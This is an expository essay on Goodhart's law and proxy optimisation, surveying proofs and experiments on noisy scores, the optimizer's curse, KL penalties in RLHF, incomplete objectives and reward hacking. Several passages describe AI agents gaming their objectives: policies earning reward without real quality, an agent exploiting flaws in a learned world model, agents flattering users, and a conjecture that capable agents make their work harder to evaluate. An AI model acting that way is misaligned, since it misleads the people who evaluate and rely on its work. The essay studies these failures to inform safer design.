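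This happens because an applicant can reach a high score by combining a fairly high true value with a fairly large error, or through a huge error alone, and the tails of the error distribution determine which is more likely. With normal errors, an applicant who scores 4.6 is about 200 times as likely to have a true value of 2.3 and an error of 2.3 as to have a true value of 0 and an error of 4.6. With the heavy-tailed errors, an applicant who scores 27 could have a true value of 3 and an error of 24, or a true value of 0 and an error of 27. A true value of 3 is about 90 times rarer than one of 0, but an error of 24 is only about 1.4 times as likely as one of 27. High true value therefore contributes almost nothing to reaching the top, and the winner is an ordinary applicant with a very large error.

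Under these errors, the winner's average true value falls as the pool grows, from roughly 0.7 with ten applicants to 0.1 with a thousand and 0.01 with a hundred thousand. This is proxy failure, but as long as errors are independent of true value, a better applicant is at least as likely to come top as a worse one, so the winner is on average no worse than an applicant chosen at random.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang work through several combinations of this kind, always assuming independence. They call Goodhart's law weak when the correlation among top scorers falls to about zero, making further selection useless, and strong when the correlation becomes negative, making further selection harmful.

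| True values | Errors | What stricter selection does |
|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly between 0 and 1 | Exponential | The correlation reaches zero and the expected true value levels off |
| Normal | Normal | The correlation fades very slowly and the expected true value keeps rising |
| Spread evenly between 0 and 1 | Power law | The expected true value rises, then falls back to the pool's average |
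| Power law | Power law with a thinner tail | The correlation approaches 1 |
| Power law | Power law with a thicker tail | The correlation becomes negative |

A power law is a heavy-tailed distribution in which the probability of a value above x shrinks like a fixed negative power of x. The last two rows show that heavy-tailed errors are harmful only when their tail is thicker than that of the true values. If a few applicants are a hundred times better than the rest, an extreme score may well be deserved.

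The third row is strong Goodhart in El-Mhamdi and Hoang's sense. But *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, a follow-up El-Mhamdi wrote with Adrien Majka, defines the forms by the expected true value. The law is strong only if that value falls to its minimum, and weak if it merely stays below its maximum. The same row is therefore weak in the follow-up, so what it means to prove a "strong Goodhart's law" depends on which definition is used.

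El-Mhamdi and Hoang also suggest a rough limit on selection when errors have thick tails. If the overall correlation between score and true value is 0.9, selecting more strictly than the top 49 per cent can be counterproductive. For a correlation of 0.99 the limit is 14 per cent, and choosing the top 1 per cent safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. By this rule, most hiring and nearly all prize committees would be too selective, but the rule doesn't apply everywhere. In their own example where both true value and error follow power laws, the harm starts only when selection is thousands of times stricter than the rule suggests.

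### Errors that depend on true value

The error in a score often depends on the quality being measured, though it is convenient to assume the two are independent. For example, weak researchers may have more reason than strong ones to pad their publication lists, in which case the worst applicants' scores have the largest errors.

The follow-up paper drops the assumption. It first takes true values and errors that are jointly normal, with variances a and b and covariance c. When the committee considers only scores above a high threshold m, the expected true value is approximately

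(a + c) / (a + b + 2c) × m.

With independent errors and equal variances, this gives half of m, as in the example of the thousand applicants. The paper concludes that the light-tailed case stays benign even when errors depend on true values, provided that true values vary more than errors do. Without that condition, light tails are not enough. Suppose the errors have four times the variance of the true values and a covariance of −1.5 with them, so that the worst applicants tend to have the most inflated scores. The fraction becomes −0.25, and every rise in the threshold lowers the expected true value, without limit.

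In the paper's second case, true values range upwards from zero, errors are heavy-tailed, and the largest errors go to the options with the smallest true values. Selection then drives the expected true value down to zero. Surprisingly, this happens faster when the errors have a thinner tail, because only an option of almost no value can then produce an error of a given size, which makes a high score stronger evidence of low value. El-Mhamdi and Hoang had already constructed a worse example, in which the expected true value falls without limit even though the errors average zero, and have the same variance, at every level of true value. Checking the scores for average bias and spread would therefore not reveal the problem.

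### Staying close to a base model

Developers of language models use a safeguard that seems well suited to this problem. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, then train the language model to produce answers that score well on it. Because the reward model is an imperfect proxy, they also penalise the language model for moving away from the base model it started from. They have better reason to trust the scores of answers that the base model would be likely to give.

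Researchers usually measure the distance between the new policy and the base model by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. They take the logarithm of the ratio of each output's probability under the new policy to its probability under the base model, then average these logarithms over the new policy's outputs. The divergence is zero if the policies are identical and grows if the new policy often produces outputs that the base model would almost never produce.

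Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that this penalty gives no guarantee when errors are heavy-tailed. Suppose the reward model's scores have the heavy-tailed errors from the hiring example. A policy that one time in a hundred gives an answer scoring above 1,000, and otherwise behaves like the base model, raises its average reward by about 20 at a KL divergence of about 0.09. If it instead gives an answer scoring above a million one time in 100,000, it still gains about 20, but the divergence is only about 0.0002. By making these answers rarer and their scores more extreme, a policy can reach any average reward at a divergence as close to zero as one likes. With standard normal scores, by contrast, a gain of 20 would require a divergence of at least 200.

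In these examples the policy acts like the base model almost all the time, so the true quality of its answers barely changes during training. Kwa and colleagues use the term "catastrophic Goodhart" for high reward with no gain in quality. The outcome is catastrophic only relative to what the developer expected, since the policy need not be worse than the base model.

The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training would find them. Kwa and colleagues think that maximising reward minus the penalty is more likely to increase both the reward and the divergence, which leaves room for real improvement. They are more worried about developers who fix the divergence at a set level. A bounded reward would prevent the problem, but it has drawbacks. For example, a trading system with a bounded reward could be penalised equally for a large loss and a ruinous one.

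Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and found mostly light ones. They searched for text with extreme scores but found little, and using the best of it in 1 per cent of answers would require a divergence of about 13 and raise reward by less than 0.03. They prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, loosening the penalty makes true quality rise without limit. Yet in training experiments, quality has fallen under optimisation pressure, and Kwa and colleagues think this is because error and quality are not independent.

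Kwa and colleagues give an example of how little the error needs to depend on true value for selection to fail. True values are standard normal. Options with a true value between −1 and 1 receive a normal error with mean zero, and all other options are scored exactly. The errors are light-tailed and unbiased at every level of true value, yet nearly all the very high scores belong to mediocre options, because only those can have large errors. The expected true value of the winners tends to 1, since options with true values just below 1 need the smallest errors to reach a high score. Kwa and colleagues state that it tends to 0, but selection stops producing gains in either case.

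### An agent's own estimates

So far the score has stood in for someone else's objective, so these results are relevant to the delegation claim. They apply equally to an agent that estimates how well each option will serve its own objective. In that case, G is the expected utility the agent would calculate with unlimited time and data, and M is the estimate it actually makes. This second application is the best mathematical support for the competence claim.

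*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes why the option with the highest estimated value tends to disappoint. Suppose three investments are each worth exactly zero, and an analyst estimates each with an error of mean zero and standard deviation 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the analyst who picks it should expect to be disappointed by that amount, even though each estimate is unbiased. The expected disappointment grows with the number of options. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* (Muehlhauser, 2011) quotes a textbook figure of about two standard deviations for thirty options.

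The optimizer's curse weakens as the options' true values move further apart. Smith and Winkler's *Correction to 'The Optimizer's Curse'* (2007) replaces some of their published figures because of an error in the simulation. When the true values are one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54, not the 0.22 first reported, but the analyst picks the best of the three options 73 per cent of the time. At three standard deviations apart, the expected disappointment is 0.07 and the analyst picks the best option 98 per cent of the time.

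*The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, stresses that the curse is over-optimism about the chosen option, which does not mean the choice was wrong. If all the estimates are equally reliable, the option with the highest estimate is still the best bet. An agent that gets 2.3 after expecting 4.6 has still done well, even though its forecast was too high.

Choices get worse when some estimates are less reliable than others. titotal, in *The best cause will disappoint you* (2026), makes this point about charities, where picking the top estimate favours the more uncertain programmes. A reader of Muehlhauser's essay gives an example with ten boxes of gold coins. The first box is labelled 50, which is exact. The other nine boxes each hold 45 coins, but their labels may be wrong by up to about twenty, and the highest is 60. Someone who picks the box with the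 highest label gets 45 coins instead of 50.

Q-learning, a standard method in reinforcement learning, builds this bias into its calculations. The agent estimates the total future reward from each action in each situation. After acting, it updates its estimate for that action using the reward it just received plus the highest estimate among the actions available next. That highest estimate tends to be too high for the same reason as the analyst's, and the update copies the excess into the estimate for the earlier action, so errors can spread backwards through a long chain of decisions. In *Double Q-learning* (2010), Hado van Hasselt tested Q-learning on simulated roulette, where a one-dollar bet loses about five cents on average and the player can leave at any time. After 100,000 rounds of updates, its estimate for every bet was still above 20 dollars.

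Van Hasselt's remedy is to learn two sets of estimates from separate experience, using one to choose the best next action and the other to value it. An action that looked good in the first set by luck has no reason to look good in the second. With Arthur Guez and David Silver, he later applied the idea to a neural network that played 49 Atari games, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2016). The median score rose from about 93 to 115 per cent of a human tester's. Overestimation had therefore been lowering the agent's scores, which it was trained to maximise, though the uncorrected agent was already nearly as good as the human.

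Planners that search inside a learned model of the world can fail more dramatically. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulate a mild form of this problem with a recommendation program serving a user whose tastes drift towards whatever they have already seen. The designers test 100,000 versions on a model of the user that gets the original tastes right but overstates their resistance to change tenfold. Across all versions, predicted and actual satisfaction scores have a correlation of 0.8. The version with the highest predicted score, 61,099, actually scores 986, while the best version available would have scored 56,539. This toy model shows how one wrong number can ruin the result of a search despite a high correlation, though El-Mhamdi and Hoang do not present it as evidence about real systems.

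David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber found the same thing with a real learning system in *World Models* (2018). They trained a neural network to imitate a video game in which the player dodges monsters' fireballs and scores a point for every time step survived. They then trained an agent entirely inside this imitation. The agent learned to move in ways that stopped the imitated monsters from firing. It survived for about 2,090 steps there but only 193 in the real game, slightly fewer than the 210 achieved by random moves. It failed even though survival was the right goal and was its objective in both places. When Ha and Schmidhuber made the imitation more random, so that the agent could no longer rely on its quirks, the agent averaged about 1,090 steps in the real game.

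The fireball agent clearly illustrates the competence claim, and the repair also supports it. A better search inside the flawed model would not have helped the agent, but exaggerating the model's uncertainty did.

### The Bayesian reply

Defenders of expected-utility maximisation can answer that none of these agents was fully rational. Before choosing, a rational agent calculates the expected true value of each option from the noisy estimates, its beliefs about their errors, and its prior, which is what it believed about the options' values before seeing any estimates.

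Smith and Winkler propose this. An unbiased estimate is right on average for an option of a given true value. But the agent knows only the estimate, so it needs the average true value of options with that estimate. For the thousand applicants, that means halving every score. The top score of 4.6 becomes 2.3, which is the true value the committee gets on average. Selection causes no further disappointment on average, because the corrected figure is right on average at every score.

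Halving every score leaves the ranking unchanged, so here the correction improves the forecast without changing who is appointed. When some scores are more reliable than others, the correction also improves the decision. A buyer who knew how unreliable the nine labels were, and roughly how many coins such boxes hold, would reduce the 60 to well below 50 and take the first box.

Sometimes the correction removes the noise almost entirely. Suppose true values are standard normal and the error is always exactly +10 or −10, with equal probability. An option with a score of −8 has a true value of either 2 or −18, and since −18 is practically impossible, the agent can be nearly certain that it is 2. With two options, an agent that goes by the raw scores gets a true value of 0.28 on average, and one that makes this inference gets 0.56. With a thousand options, the averages are closer, at about 3.0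 and 3.2, because the first agent picks the best of the several hundred options with a +10 error, which is nearly as good as the best overall.

The correction also helps with heavy tails if the agent knows about them. In the version of the hiring example where the top score is around 27, an applicant who scores 3 has an expected true value of about 0.9, while one who scores 27 has an expected true value of about 0.1. The committee should therefore reject the top scorer and appoint someone with a good but unremarkable score. If it wrongly believed the errors were normal, it would halve the 27, appoint the top scorer and expect a true value of 13.5. It would then do hardly better than if it had chosen at random, even though it had followed the Bayesian procedure correctly.

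*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) promises unbiased results only if the prior matches the world. Muehlhauser's readers complained that it was not obvious which prior to use, and Coverage Critic says the Bayesian remedies are often unrealistic for charitable funders facing poorly understood uncertainty. Abram Demski, a researcher on the theory of rational agents, once claimed that Bayesian estimates defeat regressional Goodhart. He withdrew the claim in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (2019), writing that Bayes' rule does not fully beat even this mildest mechanism.

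*AISC team report* gives three reasons why an agent will not have the beliefs it needs. First, priors are hard to specify. Second, the exact calculation may take more computing power than the agent has. Third, the actions that look best usually lie far from those the agent has data on, so optimising makes it rely on its prior where it has had the least chance to check it. Even after a Bayesian correction, the agent still chooses the highest of many imperfect estimates, so its search favours options that remain overestimated. Whether an agent smaller than its world could ever have accurate enough beliefs is a separate problem about formal reasoning.

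An agent can do well without perfect beliefs. It could notice that a predicted true value of 13.5 is absurd when true values have a standard deviation of 1, and revise its view of the errors. It could also collect fresh evidence on the leading options before choosing one. If the hiring committee could score all thousand applicants a second time, with independent normal errors, and average the two scores, the winner's expected true value would rise from 2.3 to 2.6. But the errors in the new evidence have to be independent of the earlier ones. The agent trained inside the imitated video game could have tested its plan in the same model a hundred times and got the same encouraging result. It could have learned that the monsters still fired only by playing the real game.

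## Proofs about objectives that leave out part of what matters

A score can be free of error and still mislead because it covers only part of what people want. The hiring committee might know exactly how many papers each applicant has written but nothing about how they treat their students. The danger is that what the score measures competes for resources with what it leaves out. For example, time spent writing papers is not available for students.

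### A world of scarce resources

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model this mathematically in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. A state of the world is a list of L numbers, one for each feature that a person cares about. True utility and a cost function both rise whenever any one feature rises, and the world can only be in states whose cost is within a fixed limit. Each feature also has a floor, its lowest possible value.

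The person can change the world only through a robot. The person also cannot write down all L features, so they give the robot a proxy utility function that depends on only some of them. The robot then moves the world through feasible states towards the highest possible proxy utility. The model assumes nothing else about how the robot works.

If the robot settles on a final state, every omitted feature will be at its floor. Suppose one were above its floor. Lowering it slightly would leave proxy utility unchanged, because the proxy does not depend on it, and would free some resources, because every feature is costly. The robot could then raise proxy utility by spending those resources on a feature in the proxy, so it would not have settled on that state. A pure maximiser will give up any amount of an omitted feature for even the smallest improvement in the proxy.

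Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a recommendation service. True utility is the sum of advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and the squares of these four numbers can add up to at most 100. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each, diversity and well-being start at 7 each, and nothing can fall below zero. True utility is then 16. The designers can measure revenue and engagement, so they have the program maximise the sum of those two. If it shifts resources evenly, true utility first rises to its maximum of 20, when all four features reach 5. It then falls to 14.1, with revenue and engagement at about 7.07 and the other two at zero. True utility would end up below 16 whichever two features the designers had put in the proxy.

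These proofs bear only on the delegation claim, since the robot does perfectly by its own objective. They also assume that lowering any feature always frees resources. In a report published by NeurIPS, a referee of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) remarks that assumptions of this kind are "doing a lot of work". This one matters because a competent maximiser threatens the omitted features that compete with the proxy but has reason to protect those that help to produce it. The German foresters' tables left out the soil, but rich soil made timber cheaper to grow, so a forester who understood this and wanted the most timber over two centuries would have protected it. The peasants' grazing, by contrast, competed with the spruce for land.

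### One proxy and two starting points

Optimizing a proxy can push an omitted feature to its minimum without leaving people worse off. The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, gives an example with two features, happiness (x) and beauty (y). True utility is x + y, but the proxy is x alone because beauty is hard to measure. A state is feasible if 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20 and neither x nor y is negative.

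The best feasible state has x and y both at about 3.32, for a true utility of 6.64. A robot that maximises x pushes y down to zero. Since 2^0 is 1, that leaves 19 for 2^x, so x reaches about 4.25. True utility is then also 4.25, wherever the robot started. Maximising this proxy therefore harms people if the robot started at (3, 3), where true utility was 6, but helps them if it started at (2, 2), where true utility was 4.

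| Beauty (y) | Highest affordable happiness (x) | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.58 | 6.58 |
| 2 | 4.00 | 6.00 |
| 1 | 4.17 | 5.17 |
| 0 | 4.25 | 4.25 |

Giving up the first of these three units of beauty adds 0.42 units of happiness, the second adds 0.17 and the third only 0.08. The robot makes the third trade as readily as the first. From (2, 2) it could raise x to 4 without changing y, which would bring true utility to 6, but it then continues and loses most of that gain.

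Neth suggests measuring the damage against either the best possible state or the starting state. Maximising the proxy gives about 2.4 units less true utility than the best state, so measuring beauty and maximising true utility instead is worthwhile if doing so would use up less than that. Compared with the starting state, maximising the proxy lowers true utility by 1.75 units from (3, 3) and raises it by 0.25 from (2, 2).

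The proof that omitted features end at their floors holds even if the features in the proxy have no value of their own. Suppose a department cares only about the quality of its research but uses the number of papers as its proxy, because the two were correlated in the past. If quality and quantity compete for the same hours, maximising the number of papers drives quality to its floor. Neth offers this to explain why correlations disappear under optimisation pressure.

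### Conditions for a loss

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem relies on a condition that Neth calls Compactness. It requires, roughly, that for any level of true utility, moving far enough in any direction leads to states that either exceed the cost limit or fall below that level.

Neth's example satisfies this condition. Happiness can never exceed 4.32, because 2^4.32 is 20, so a robot that keeps lowering beauty eventually gains almost no happiness by doing so. If beauty could fall to −10, the robot would lower it that far, and true utility would end at about −5.7. With a floor of −100, it would end at about −95.7. The theorem states that Compactness holds exactly when, for every incomplete proxy and every level of true utility, the robot will end at or below that level if the floor of an omitted feature is low enough.

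Compactness fails if true utility is x + 2y, the resource limit is x + y ≤ 5 and the proxy is y. Each unit of x that the robot gives up frees enough resources for one unit of y, which is worth twice as much. Wherever the floor lies, the proxy leads to the best feasible state, even though it leaves out x completely. Compactness is more likely to hold when features have diminishing returns or need more resources per unit as they grow, so that the same resources add less true utility. At the robot's final state of (4.25, 0), a small amount of resources would add nineteen times as much true utility if used for beauty instead of happiness.

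Neth objects that Compactness is too weak to explain proxy failure, because it guarantees a loss only if floors are low enough, and actual floors may not be. The example that starts at (2, 2) satisfies Compactness, yet the proxy leaves people better off. Neth also finds the condition too strong, because it excludes every utility function with a lower limit. Suppose we rescale x + y to lie between 0 and 1 without changing how the states rank. The robot behaves as before and does the same harm, but Compactness no longer holds, because every state now has a utility above 0, and so the affordable states with a utility of at least 0 extend downwards without limit.

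Neth is right about this. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell asked when losses can be arbitrarily large, which is impossible if utility has a lower limit. But a department deciding whether to adopt publication targets only needs to know whether the targets would leave it worse off, which is a different question from the one the theorem answers.

Neth proposes two other conditions. One, Minimal Balance, requires that every feasible state with the highest true utility has at least one omitted feature above its floor. A robot that drives all omitted features to their floors then cannot reach any of the best states. The condition is easy to accept in most cases, since the best possible future for a department surely includes some significant papers. It can fail when the omitted features take many resources and matter little, because the best plan then gives them up. But the conclusion gives little reason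 to reject a proxy, because almost every way of making decisions falls short of the best possible state.

Actual Balance is a stricter condition. It requires that some omitted feature starts above its floor, and that every feasible state with that feature at its floor is worse than the starting state. Maximising the proxy then certainly ends in a loss. The starting point (3, 3) meets this condition, but (2, 2) does not. No feasible state without beauty is worth more than 4.25, which is less than the value of (3, 3). The condition depends only on how states are ranked, so rescaling utility does not affect it.

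Neth defends Actual Balance on the grounds that the world is already somewhat well-rounded. However, the condition is very close to the conclusion it supports, because once we know that omitted features end at their floors, Actual Balance adds only that this would be worse than the status quo. The strength of the argument therefore depends on the evidence about particular features. It is strong when the other features have no value without the omitted one, as when a department publishes a great deal and none of it is true. It is weaker when an institution starts in a bad state, or when something keeps the omitted feature's floor high. If a legal minimum kept beauty at 3 or above, the robot that started at (3, 3) would end at (3.58, 3), and true utility would rise from 6 to 6.58.

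The condition is also hard for designers to check, since they may have omitted a feature because they never thought of it. Neth sees a dilemma for anyone applying decision theory, because a complete utility function is usually too complicated to write down and an incomplete one is open to proxy failure.

### Before the proxy reaches its maximum

All these results describe where the robot ends up in the long run. Neth stresses that they imply nothing about how fast it gets there. A waiting-time target that would ruin a hospital after a century of increasing pressure to meet it could still be a good policy for the next ten years.

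True utility could fall immediately in this model, because the robot could destroy a large amount of an omitted feature for a tiny gain in the proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell exclude such waste by assuming that the robot gives up omitted features only to free resources for features in the proxy. They then prove that any small enough improvement in the proxy also improves true utility if the proxy consists of the features on which extra resources currently add the most true utility, and if those features contribute to the proxy as they do to true utility.

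In Neth's example, suppose the robot starts at (2, 4), which uses the entire budget of 20. At that point, a unit of resources adds four times as much true utility when spent on happiness as when spent on beauty. Trading beauty for happiness raises true utility from 6 to 6.64, where the two features are equal, and further trading lowers it. A NeurIPS referee pointed out that designers would need to know the true utility function to identify the right features, and could then give that function to the robot. Plans to change the proxy as the world changes have the same problem.

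Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider a robot that must leave all omitted features exactly as they were. With a suitable proxy, any increase in proxy utility then also increases true utility. The same referee objected that this works only if nothing but the robot changes the world. If the proxy omits the height of a growing tree, the robot has to keep cutting the tree back to its original height. The robot would also need to monitor features that nobody was able to list.

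Another referee rejected the whole setting because it assumes an agent that can do anything the resources allow, whereas engineers build AI systems for specific tasks and test them. This is a serious objection to the theorem about floors, since a program that only orders videos may lower a community's well-being but can hardly drive it to the lowest possible value. The objection is somewhat weaker now than it was in 2020, because developers now give language models tools for many kinds of work.

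### Paying for what can be measured

Economists already had a theory of agents who neglect whatever their employer cannot measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, consider an employee who divides effort among several tasks. The employer sees only noisy measures of the results and pays a fixed amount plus a bonus for each measure. The best contract for the two of them together maximises

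B(t) − C(t) − ½ r αᵀΣα.

Here t is the list of efforts, B is their benefit to the employer and C is their cost to the employee. The last term is the cost of an unpredictable income. It grows with the employee's dislike of risk (r), the bonus rates (α) and the noise in the measures (Σ). The employer can't choose the efforts directly, because the employee picks the ones that maximize pay minus C. Holmstrom and Milgrom mainly study the case where C depends only on total effort, so a bonus for one task draws effort away from the others.

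Their leading example is a proposal to pay teachers according to pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would spend less time encouraging curiosity and good writing, and recommended a fixed wage instead. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that the critics can be right even if the tests are accurate and teachers respond strongly to bonuses. In general, the harder it is to measure one task, the weaker the bonuses should be for any other task that competes with it for attention. An employer can also put the easily measured tasks in one job, with strong incentives, and the rest in another. The teachers in Chicago who spent less time on science and social studies behaved as this model predicts.

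A fixed wage works only if the employee does some of the unmeasured work without a bonus, as most teachers do. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's robot wouldn't, because it only maximises its proxy. A designer can't weaken its incentives by dividing the proxy by ten either, because the robot would still rank its options in the same order.

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, adapt the multitask model to AI agents and allow for some concern of this kind. An agent's work has N dimensions of quality, and the evaluation covers only K of them. If w is the true importance of a dimension and r is the weight the evaluation gives it, the agent acts as if the dimension had the weight

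- λr + (1 − λ)w if the evaluation covers it;
- (1 − λ)w if it does not.

The number λ, between 0 and 1, measures how far the evaluation drives the agent's behaviour. Wang and Huang prove that when the agent has a limited budget of effort with diminishing returns, it puts too little effort into the dimensions that the evaluation leaves out, and its work is worth less than it could be. They conclude that reward hacking is a "structural equilibrium", which developers cannot remove by fixing one fault after another.

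The loss may be small, however. Suppose an agent has 100 hours to write a report whose readability and accuracy matter equally, and each is worth the square root of the hours spent on it. The ideal is 50 hours on each, for a total of 14.1. Now suppose the evaluation covers only readability, at its true weight. If λ is 0.5, the agent spends 80 hours on readability and 20 on accuracy, and the total is 13.4, about 5 per cent below the ideal. If λ is 0.9, it spends 99 hours on readability and the loss is 23 per cent. Either way, the client gets a useful report. As with Minimal Balance, Wang and Huang compare the outcome with the ideal, not with what the client had before.

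Wang and Huang say that no alignment researcher should deny their axioms. But their proof also assumes that the agent's choices fit this particular mixture of weights, with λ above zero, and that assumption is easier to dispute. For example, an agent could check its facts carefully because errors make a report harder to read.

Wang and Huang also suggest that developers could use their model before releasing an agent. Developers can often calculate from a reward model how much weight it gives each dimension. If it gives users' satisfaction more weight relative to accuracy than the developers would, they should expect the agent to flatter users. The developers still have to supply the true weights. Wang and Huang's prediction that an agent puts too much effort into every dimension the evaluation overvalues is too strong. Suppose the report has three equally important dimensions, and the evaluation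 gives one of them twice its true weight, another ten times its true weight and the third none. With λ at 0.5, the agent spends only about 7 hours on the dimension with double weight, when the ideal is 33.

Wang and Huang also argue that reward hacking gets worse without limit as agents acquire more tools. They assume that each tool adds at least one dimension of quality, and so does each pair of tools that interact. If all pairs interact, 10 tools bring at least 55 dimensions and 100 tools bring at least 5,050. These assumptions do imply that an evaluation team whose work grows only in proportion to the number of tools will cover a shrinking share of the dimensions.

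Wang and Huang then infer that less coverage means more distortion, which does not follow from their theorem. In their model, an agent with no evaluation follows the true weights and produces no distortion. Low coverage can also do little harm. If the report has 101 equally important dimensions and the evaluation gives one of them its true weight and ignores the rest, the loss with λ at 0.5 is about 0.5 per cent, compared with 5 per cent when there were two dimensions. But if the evaluation gives that one dimension as much weight as all 101 deserve together, the loss is about 80 per cent. The share of quality evaluated matters less here than how strongly the evaluation pushes the agent towards that share. Developers could still test the claim by giving the same model more tools and checking whether the quality of its unevaluated work declines.

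Wang and Huang end their paper with conjectures. They suspect that beyond some level of capability, an agent will spend part of its effort on making its work harder to evaluate, and that just above this level a more capable agent may serve its principal worse. Their argument requires that an agent gain steadily more from manipulation as its capability grows, which they have not proved. They also assume that a fixed evaluation never covers more of an agent's work as the agent becomes more capable, which they acknowledge is plausible but deniable.

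### Why well-run systems have more to lose

If the same proxy can help from one starting point and harm from another, how often it helps depends on where people usually start. In his essay *Constructing Goodhart*, John Wentworth argues that they usually start where it will do harm. His model is the nail factory from the Soviet joke, where the value of the output depends on the number, size and strength of the nails. Buying another machine affects value only by raising the number of nails, so that number is a good guide to how many machines to buy. But a smaller mould produces more nails and also makes each one smaller.

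Even then, the proxy need not do harm. A mould picked at random would be as likely to be too big as too small. If a factory's nails were too big to be useful, shrinking the mould would let it make more nails, and more useful ones.

Wentworth points out that real factories are not random. When a change improves one thing and makes nothing else worse, managers usually agree to it quickly. Once they have made all such changes, the factory is Pareto-optimal: nobody can improve one aspect without making another worse. Making more nails must then reduce their size or strength. This may still be worthwhile at first if the managers have been too perfectionist, as trading beauty for happiness was at (2, 4). With enough pressure to make more nails, though, the factory passes the best balance and the value of its output falls.

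On this account, a crude target is more dangerous the better an institution is run. The English hospitals fit the account if they had room to shorten waits without neglecting other work, though extra spending may have created some of that room. At Bristol Eye Hospital, new patients apparently competed with existing ones for the same appointments, and the target did serious harm. Wentworth gives no data for his view that most systems are close to Pareto-optimal, and anyone who has worked in a large organisation can probably think of an obvious improvement that nobody has made.

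The discussion below the essay adds a reason why people choose proxies that later fail. Someone has to find a proxy convincing before it is adopted, and it is most convincing while there are resources to spare, because people can then improve what they measure without sacrificing anything else. A department may have seen its paper count and research quality rise together for ten years, but only because its staff had time for both.

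## How much information a safe objective needs

Someone who wants a robot to clean the house should not have to describe everything else they value first. They might hope to leave most of it out, but how much can they omit and still get an objective that is safe to maximise?

### Proxies that can never mislead

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines when a proxy is safe however hard an agent pursues it. A policy is a rule for what the agent does in each situation, and its expected return is the total reward it earns on average. A true reward function and a proxy are hackable if some policy has a higher expected return than another on the proxy but a lower one on the true reward. Otherwise the pair is unhackable, and a change of policy that raises the expected return on the proxy can never lower it on the true reward.

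"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, although the owner would rather have two clean rooms than one. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, as long as the robot either cleans a room or leaves it. The kitchen is worth no more than either rewarded room, so leaving it out cannot reverse a comparison. Ignoring differences in value is also safe within limits. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that gives 1 for each is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, that proxy becomes hackable, because the attic and bedroom together score 2 against the kitchen's 1 but are worth only 2.5 to the owner.

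These proxies are no longer safe if the robot can act at random. For example, a robot that cleans only the kitchen is worth 1 a day to the owner, while one that cleans the whole house at random one day in six and otherwise does nothing is worth 0.5 a day on average. The proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom reverses this ranking, giving the first robot 0 and the second 0.33.

Skalse and colleagues study environments with finitely many states and actions, where an agent may use any stochastic policy, meaning one that can choose actions at random. They prove that two reward functions are unhackable in this setting only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same return. A policy's expected return is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state, so each reward function corresponds to a direction in the space of those frequencies.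 If two reward functions have different directions, some small change of policy raises the return under one and lowers it under the other, and an agent that can use any stochastic policy can make that change.

Considering only nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies does not help, because small changes in every direction are still possible. In a summary of the work, *Defining and Characterising Reward Hacking*, Joar Skalse adds that the same holds for policies close to a base policy, so keeping a language model near its starting point does not make its reward model unhackable. With a finite list of policies, an unhackable proxy always exists that ranks them slightly differently from the true reward. Skalse doubts this is much use, because the proxy can be the true reward function with a tiny alteration.

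But hackable means only that failure is possible. A robot that maximises the attic-and-bedroom proxy cleans at least two of the three rooms, which most owners would accept. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking" and that their definition is arguably too strict. It counts a proxy as hackable if it ranks any two policies in the wrong order, even if training would never find one of them. For example, a policy that solves climate change would have a low proxy reward and a high true reward, but a robot learning to wash dishes is unlikely to discover it. They nevertheless conclude that learned reward functions "cannot be safely optimized", which is more than the theorem shows. Their practical advice, to train a policy in a controlled setting and test it before releasing it, does not depend on that conclusion.

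A developer may need a much weaker guarantee. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves one that covers only two policies, a reference policy and the policy that maximises a repaired proxy. The true reward and the repaired proxy are unhackable relative to these two policies, so if the second policy scores higher on the repaired proxy, it is no worse than the reference policy under the true reward. This answers Neth's question of whether a proxy would leave people worse off than they are now.

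### Objectives that judge only outcomes

Unhackability is all or nothing, so a designer cannot use it to work out how much information is enough for an acceptable result. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, try to measure this in bits. They study consequentialist objectives, which score outcomes regardless of how the agent brought them about. The alternative is to score actions, as when developers train a system to imitate people. Scoring outcomes is attractive because a designer can reward a cure for cancer without knowing how to find one. It also leaves the agent free to use methods nobody has thought of.

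In their model, the true reward gives every outcome a value between −1 and 1. The designer sends the agent a message about this reward, and the agent builds a proxy from the message. The agent then learns exactly how its environment works and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. The proxy cannot contain more bits about the true reward than the message did, so a minimum for the proxy's information is also a minimum for the message's length.

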